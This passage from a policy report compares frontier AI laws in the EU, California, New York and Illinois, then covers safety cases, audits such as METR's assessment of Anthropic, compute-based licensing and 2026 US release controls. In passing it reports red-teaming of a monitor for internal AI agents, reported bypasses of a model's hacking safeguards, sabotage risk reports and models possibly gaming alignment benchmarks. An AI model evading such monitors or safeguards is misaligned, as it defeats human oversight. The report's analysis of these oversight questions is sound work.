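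An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later California law, SB 813, is to provide certified independent verifiers by 2028. Developers don't have to use them. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), an audit under SB 813 is relevant if someone later sues the developer over harm caused by its AI, but it doesn't decide the case.

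### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Cooley's guide, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amended version copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the 10^26 threshold.

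The amendments to New York's RAISE Act reduced the role of compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original act used compute to decide which developers were large enough for the fuller duties. The amended act uses California's revenue test instead. Legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An audit requirement was also dropped after months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

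For Larkfield, the main differences from California are a shorter reporting deadline and a registration requirement. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Once it is a large developer, it must also register its names, addresses, contacts and main owners with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers share the cost of running the scheme. A developer that fails to register faces a fine of $1,000 a day.

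Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house. The act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, the same 72-hour deadline and a similar register, but adds an annual independent audit. The audits and published frameworks become mandatory on January 1, 2028. A newly large developer gets a 90-day grace period, so Larkfield's audit duty would begin on March 31, 2028.

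The auditor must have experience with technical experts in the safety of frontier models, and neither it nor Larkfield may have a financial interest in the other. Larkfield pays the fee, which can't depend on the result. Larkfield must also give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, although it may insist that the auditor reads them on Larkfield's premises and takes no copies. The report must assess Larkfield's internal controls and describe any material departures from its duties. Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

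The audit covers compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, reports and statements. An auditor could find that Larkfield skipped a biology test it had promised to run. If Larkfield had never promised the test, skipping it would not violate the framework, and the act itself sets no minimum level of safety for models.

The table compares what each law requires of a developer subject to its fullest duties.

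| | Trigger | What the developer must disclose | Who checks it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Notification to the Commission; technical documentation on request, including training compute; serious incidents | The AI Office, which can test models or appoint experts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
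| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks; critical incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration; critical incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
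| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | An independent auditor every year from 2028; the state's emergency agency and attorney general review incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The penalties differ more than the duties do. Larkfield, with revenue of $600 million, could face a European fine of about $18 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion could face a European fine of $600 million, but its maximum penalty for a first violation in any of the three states would still be $1 million.

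More states may adopt the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template shared by the three states, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI and has its own arrangements for testing models before release. All three states allow a developer to meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits.

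### A threshold that developers apply to themselves

None of the four laws requires anything of compute providers. A developer counts its own operations and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Northgate, the cloud firm in the earlier examples, does not have to identify Larkfield, report its chip-hours or confirm its figures. The rescinded Executive Order 14110 did place some duties on providers, but only for foreign customers.

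In the United States, the developer doesn't have to disclose the result. SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to include training compute, and the New York and Illinois acts don't list it among the items they specify for their registers. A state official who wanted to know whether Larkfield's model had used 9.5 × 10^25 operations or 1.05 × 10^26 would have to ask the company, rely on outside estimates or wait for an employee to come forward. In the EU, Larkfield would at least have to state a figure, which the Commission could question.

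The Illinois audit doesn't close this gap, because only a company that already accepts that it is a large frontier developer will hire an auditor. If Larkfield stops counting at 9.5 × 10^25, no auditor will check the count. Northgate's records could give the state reason to ask questions, but they cover everything Larkfield ran, so the state would still have to examine Larkfield's own logs.

Self-declaration probably does little harm for now. The best-known developers are far above the threshold and publish safety frameworks anyway, and the state duties cost little compared with a large training run, so a company gains little by hiding a run. This could change, because more companies will be near the threshold as the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations grows, and each new duty, such as a yearly audit, makes staying below it more attractive.

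Revenue is easier to check than compute, since companies keep accounts for investors and tax authorities. But a revenue test can miss important developers. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, spend it on training a very capable model for internal use, and have no revenue. It would be a frontier developer under the state laws but not a large one, so it wouldn't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor. The spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover it.

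### What California has yet to decide

SB 53 leaves many practical questions to the officials who carry it out. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is meant to guide them. They name three early choices that will shape the system for years: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the answers. One writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI.

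Singer, Ziosi and colleagues interpret SB 53 as a system of trust and verification. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise, and public bodies then verify what they claim. The act sets out the developers' role in detail but provides little for verification. Officials can receive reports and sue over violations, but the act doesn't provide for inspectors or give the state access to models. The researchers acknowledge that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also argue that the law's purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. That is a reasonable defence of a first step, but the quality of the evidence still depends on whether anyone can check it.

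John Bailey is more content with disclosure. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, he calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument for letting developers write their own frameworks, since a list of compulsory tests drawn up in 2024 would have been out of date by 2026. It applies less well to the compute count, a single number that an outsider with the right records could check.

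California may soon add stronger checks. Moses reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies until November 16 to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Most of these measures would put more people inside the developers, and none of those Moses lists involves cloud firms.

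By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine whom the law covers. The legislature would have to pass any changes into law. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for such updates, but warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively harmless models. In Europe, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member states.

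SB 53 requires the department to consider whether the test is simple and whether developers can work out before training if the law will apply to them. Both criteria favour keeping a compute threshold over switching to a test of capabilities. The department must also aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The current threshold meets that criterion only in principle, because cloud firms are best placed to verify it and California places no requirements on them. The department could recommend that developers support their compute counts with a provider's records, but this would not help with Google or Meta, which own their data centres.

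## Safety cases and audits of developers

A regulator can use a threshold to decide which developers to examine, but someone then has to judge whether their models are safe enough. Usually, the developer explains why it believes a model is safe in a document called a safety case, and outsiders audit the company to check that explanation. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. Most of what is publicly known about examining frontier developers so far comes from voluntary arrangements, many of them between Anthropic and the nonprofit evaluator METR.

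### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed how AI developers could do the same, and described four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the system can't cause a catastrophe.
- Control: the measures around the system are strong enough to prevent one.
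- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but will behave as intended.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system safe, an argument meant for AI much more powerful than today's.

A regulator that sets a compute threshold is in effect making an inability argument for every developer below it, namely that their models are not capable enough to cause serious harm. That argument is becoming harder to make for frontier models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that models now score too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for the tests to reveal much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Developers who can't show inability have to argue that their models are controlled or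 trustworthy, and the amount of compute they used is not evidence of either.

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer from earlier sections, has a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. It can't argue inability, so it argues control. Its top claim is that offering the model to customers through Larkfield's own service, with safeguards on, does not materially raise the risk that an amateur makes a dangerous pathogen. Four sub-claims support this:

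| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| People can reach the model only through Larkfield's service | A security audit and a trial break-in that failed | An employee copies the model's parameters |
| A filter blocks requests for help with pathogens | Outside testers made 300 attempts to get past it, and none succeeded | An attacker finds a method the testers didn't think of |
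| Staff close the accounts of people who keep trying | Records of drills, with the time staff took to respond | An attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts |
| Every customer's requests go through the filter that the testers tried | Configuration records from the day of release | Someone later changes the filter or leaves some requests out |

The claim covers a particular use of the model as well as the model itself. If Larkfield published the parameters, the whole argument would no longer hold, even though the model and its training compute would be the same.

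The testers' 300 failed attempts also rule out only success rates above about 1%, and only for attackers who use similar methods. If 1% of attempts could get past the filter, 300 in a row would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

The assumption most likely to fail is that every request keeps going through the filter. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that flag dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its rating of chemical and biological risk. A safety case that relied on the classifier during those months would have been too optimistic, even if the classifier had done well in tests.

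### Safety cases written so far

The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the institute's researchers have since written a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities and sketched a safety case that relies on control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites a 2025 example, by Clymer and five others, about safeguards against misuse. These are examples for developers to follow, not assessments of particular products.

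Anthropic has published risk reports that work much like safety cases. The first, a pilot from summer 2025, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the report's top claim as the risk being "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts for that review and for METR's March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

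In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided almost no evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In an updated version of the review, METR noted that much of the other evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public. Someone with only the published report could therefore have questioned its logic but not checked its facts.

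### Scope, access and independence

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and several of his 47 co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing.

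An audit can cover the model, its safeguards, the company's security and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and how. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Auditors might test Larkfield's public product thoroughly while its staff use a version without the filter. They might find the customer login secure but never examine the servers that hold the company's training methods. Larkfield might also change the filter a week after the audit ends.

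Auditors' access also affects what they notice. They can use public documents to check whether Larkfield's statements are consistent. They can test the model through the customer interface, but they need internal data, such as test logs and records of release decisions, to learn whether Larkfield reported its own tests honestly. Interviews help them find out whether staff follow the written procedures.

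Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users at the end of 2025. Even evaluators with more access relied on what companies told them. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

In October 2026, Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices.

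Deep access makes each auditor another place from which someone could steal a developer's secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. It believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

An auditor's independence depends partly on money and partly on who controls publication. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. METR had better terms for a larger assessment in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing information.

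### Levels of assurance

Audits vary widely, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that outsiders know how far they can rely on an audit's result.

| Level | Length and access | What an outsider could conclude | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one system through an interface, and some internal information | Standard tests found no glaring problem in that system | Gaps between documents and practice; undeclared training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
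| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, internal documents, compute allocation records and staff | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; undeclared training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | No undeclared training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
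| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 with enough investment.

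Under AAL-2, auditors see how the company says it allocates its compute, but they assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. To rule out a secret training run, they need the complete compute accounts of AAL-3. Compute records are therefore most valuable to an auditor who doesn't trust the company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training compute, headcount, the use of AI inside the company and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

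Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The assessment resembles AAL-2 in length and access to records, though it covered the pace of research and not the quality of Anthropic's safeguards.

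Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

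METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One researcher at the company said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic's may have done so a year later for the same reason. The change at Anthropic is visible in public scores, so this argument doesn't depend on inside information. METR had evidence that might settle the matter, but readers can't see it.

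Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said this information could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

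METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

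In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible but gave a false impression of certainty.

### Which findings compute data could have supplied

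Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A regulator who watched only Anthropic's training compute would therefore have had little reason to suspect it.

METR needed test scores to estimate the speed, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The finding about the August report came from reading two versions of a document. Compute records could have given some indication of one useful fact, the date when most employees got access to a new internal model, because inference inside the company would probably have risen.

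Compute data was essential for ruling out training compute as the cause, and it may matter just as much for deciding how much credit AI deserves. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% is too high because Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

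Labour here includes work done by AI. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, since 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the increase, and some of that may come from new employees. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half, and says the result does not depend on this equation.

His argument is compatible with METR's finding, because compute for experiments can grow faster even if compute for training does not. But a cloud firm's bill doesn't separate the two, so testing the argument would require Anthropic's internal records of how its chips were used. METR had planned a related check of how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped it midway.

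### Objections to relying on audits

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that auditors have many standards to apply yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors start with the company's own policies, existing law and industry practice. That works for factual questions, such as whether Larkfield ran the tests it reported, but it doesn't tell an auditor how much risk is acceptable. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that others can develop standards, but developing them is difficult when the most informative parts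 are redacted.

Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

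METR has shown some independence by publishing criticism of Anthropic more than once, but it also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, standard contracts, and a public body with power to discipline auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to fund the audit. These measures would reduce the conflicts of interest, but it would still take a law to stop a company from dismissing its auditor at any time.

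Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. The same effort at sixty companies would keep about 36 people busy for a year. Money is a lesser problem, because an AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost less than 2% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for renting the chips for a 10^26-operation run. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation scheme, teams drawn from several organisations, and more automation. None of these will produce many experienced examiners quickly, so regulators will still need a filter such as compute.

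A well-written document can also hide poor practice. A developer might show auditors its best-behaved product, or describe a careful release procedure that managers routinely skip. Auditors can test the practice directly. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities that a description of the system might have left out. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

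Such tests catch carelessness well but fraud less well, because the company usually chooses which systems to show. METR acknowledged after its 2025 review that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game them.

### Confirming that a developer declared every large training run

An auditor who suspects concealment needs evidence that the developer doesn't control, and a compute provider can supply some. Suppose Larkfield gives its auditor a list of all its training runs above 10^26 operations in the past year. Northgate, its cloud provider, confirms that it billed Larkfield for 800 million chip-hours in that time. Larkfield's internal logs match 770 million of them to declared training runs, experiments and customer service, which leaves 30 million unexplained. At 40% utilisation, each chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so the missing hours could have produced at most

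30,000,000 × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

To complete a run of 10^26 operations in the unexplained hours, the chips would have had to work at 93% of their peak speed, far above the assumed 40%. The auditor can conclude that those hours don't contain a run above the threshold, though they could contain a smaller one.

Larkfield could still have labelled a secret training run as experiments or as serving customers. To check for this, the auditor would ask for the files produced by some of the largest jobs in the logs and compare the log entries for those jobs with Northgate's records of network traffic. Any job that served customers should show heavy traffic.

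An auditor with access to Larkfield's accounts can also uncover a training run split between Northgate and a competitor, because Larkfield has to pay both. The auditor can find the second contract and add the chip-hours together. Google and Meta would have no outside bill to compare with the logs, so the auditor would have to start by counting the company's own chips. Brundage and colleagues add that a company's failure to account for its compute would itself be informative, because either the company doesn't fully understand its own activities or it is trying to mislead the auditor.

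## Licences that tie access to compute to safety practices

An auditor who finds that Larkfield AI guards its models badly can write a critical report, but the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would still let Larkfield start its next training run. Under a licensing system, Larkfield would need a regulator's permission first, and compute providers would refuse to run the job without it. Records of chip use would show which developers need a licence, the regulator would examine each developer to decide whether to grant one, and control over chips would make a refusal hard to ignore.

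*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) presented an early version of this idea. It proposed safety standards for frontier developers, duties to register and report, and ways to make developers comply, and it considered licences as one of those ways. The standards included risk assessments before release and outside scrutiny of the model.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting developers train potentially risky frontier models only if they submit to oversight. A company that refused could not assemble the chips for a frontier training run. Heim and colleagues describe how cloud firms could enforce this by checking that developers have a licence, turning away those that don't, and refusing to host unlicensed models. Withholding chips would stop even a company rich enough to absorb a fine, because it can't train a model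 without them.

### A licensed training run, step by step

No government runs such a system yet. The example below combines Belfield's stages with the provider checks that Heim and colleagues propose, and its deadlines and conditions are invented. Larkfield plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 of Northgate's chips. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation, the run takes

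2 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 5 million seconds,

or about 58 days.

Larkfield notifies the regulator three months before the run starts, giving its size, purpose, location and dates. Northgate reports the booking separately, so the regulator would know if a developer reserved 100,000 chips without sending a notice.

Larkfield then submits a safety case for the training run. The model doesn't exist yet, so the evidence is indirect: test results from smaller models, a forecast of the new model's capabilities, and a plan for testing it during training. Larkfield also explains how it will protect the model's parameters from theft. Belfield points to a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A developer at level three can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a hostile state takes level four or five. In 2024, he wrote that no company had reached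 level three, so a regulator that required it then would have had to refuse every applicant.

The regulator then decides whether to license the run. Belfield compares this to the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. He thinks a run should go ahead only if the regulator is confident that the risks are low enough. Suppose the regulator gives Larkfield a licence for one run of up to 2 × 10^26 operations in two named buildings, on condition that Larkfield tests the model after every 5 × 10^25 operations (about every two weeks).

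Northgate looks up the licence in the regulator's register and confirms it belongs to the company that signed the contract. It can convert the limit into about 139 million chip-hours and meter the cluster against that figure. Heim and colleagues compare providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny boarding under rules somebody else wrote.

During the run, inspectors compare Northgate's usage reports with Larkfield's logs. Belfield describes another check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

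Suppose the inspectors find on day 30 that dozens of contractors can copy the model's parameters, contrary to the security plan. The regulator suspends the licence and Northgate stops the job. Larkfield can restart from its last saved copy once it has fixed the problem, so it loses little work. But leaving 100,000 chips idle costs about $2.4 million a day, at the price of about $1 a chip-hour implied by Heim and Koessler's cost estimate. Belfield would also allow penalties for the developer and the data centre, depending on who was at fault.

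Belfield adds a second approval, which Larkfield would need before releasing the finished model. The regulator would base its decision on independent tests of the model and its safeguards, and could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training first. Northgate could refuse to serve the model to the public until Larkfield had this approval. But if Larkfield had already published the parameters, Northgate could do nothing about copies on other people's chips.

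Compute gives the regulator much less control over a company like Google, which has its own data centres and designs its own chips. No outside provider can deny Google compute, so the regulator would have to rely on ordinary legal orders or restrict future chip production. Larkfield could also look for a provider in a country without licensing. Heim and colleagues say their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it, and Belfield suggests that only countries with certified regulation should be able to import the most advanced chips.

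Belfield's plan also depends on capabilities continuing to rise with compute. He writes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. Both have happened to some extent since 2024, so a licence for large training runs would miss a greater number of dangerous models today than it would have then.

### Bills that come close to licensing

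CSIS notes that California's failed SB 1047 of 2024 would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers. More recent federal bills mostly leave providers out, and none of the bills described below would create the full system.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the nearest equivalent in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the threshold as 10^26 operations and the fine for violations as at least $1 million a day. Publishing an open model would count as a release. Developers would have to take part in the testing programme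 to release a model, and the results would inform possible licensing procedures later. The department would also have to propose ways to continuously monitor hardware and cloud computing, which would bring the bill closer to Belfield's design.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would instead select models by capability. It would require developers to give the federal government access to the most capable models, but they would not need approval to release them or have to fix problems found in testing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the result as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

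*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes how the bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would federally license independent verification organisations to examine developers. According to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, only the top tier of roughly five companies would have to retain one. Every developer would have transparency and reporting duties from the day it crossed the compute threshold, even if it had no revenue. An earlier federal draft relied on revenue alone, so a well-funded developer with no revenue could have trained frontier models without any duties. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule.

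### What the US government did in 2026

While Congress considered these bills, the Trump administration began to control the release of some models without a new law. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. In May, President Trump withdrew a draft executive order hours before its signing ceremony. He signed a later version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

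The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

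Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The two sides describe the danger differently. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that researchers had found a way past the safeguards, giving access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but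 the government's letter gave no specific details against which to check the company's account.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive.

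On June 26, the department let listed trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5. It lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

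OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

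The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August but has not published it. In November, it declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He had made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argued that the administration's steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, although no single step created a licensing system. The export controls on Anthropic also served as an implicit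 threat to everyone else.

OpenAI's behaviour supports him. It had planned an open launch, but two weeks after the action against Anthropic it changed its plans and waited for clearance. However, the arrangements of June and July had the power of a licence without the application process, published criteria and route of appeal that an ordinary licensing system has. Outsiders can't read the framework, so it is harder to tell how far that description still applies.

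### Capability selected the models

These models came to the government's attention because of their cyber capabilities, not their compute. The executive order contains no compute threshold. The action against Anthropic followed a report about safeguards on a model with known hacking abilities, and OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do before its launch. The unpublished framework might include a compute figure, but there is no public evidence that one played any part in these decisions.

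The government also couldn't have used training compute to make its June 26 decision, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. It decided based on who would use the model, allowing some organisations to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed offline.

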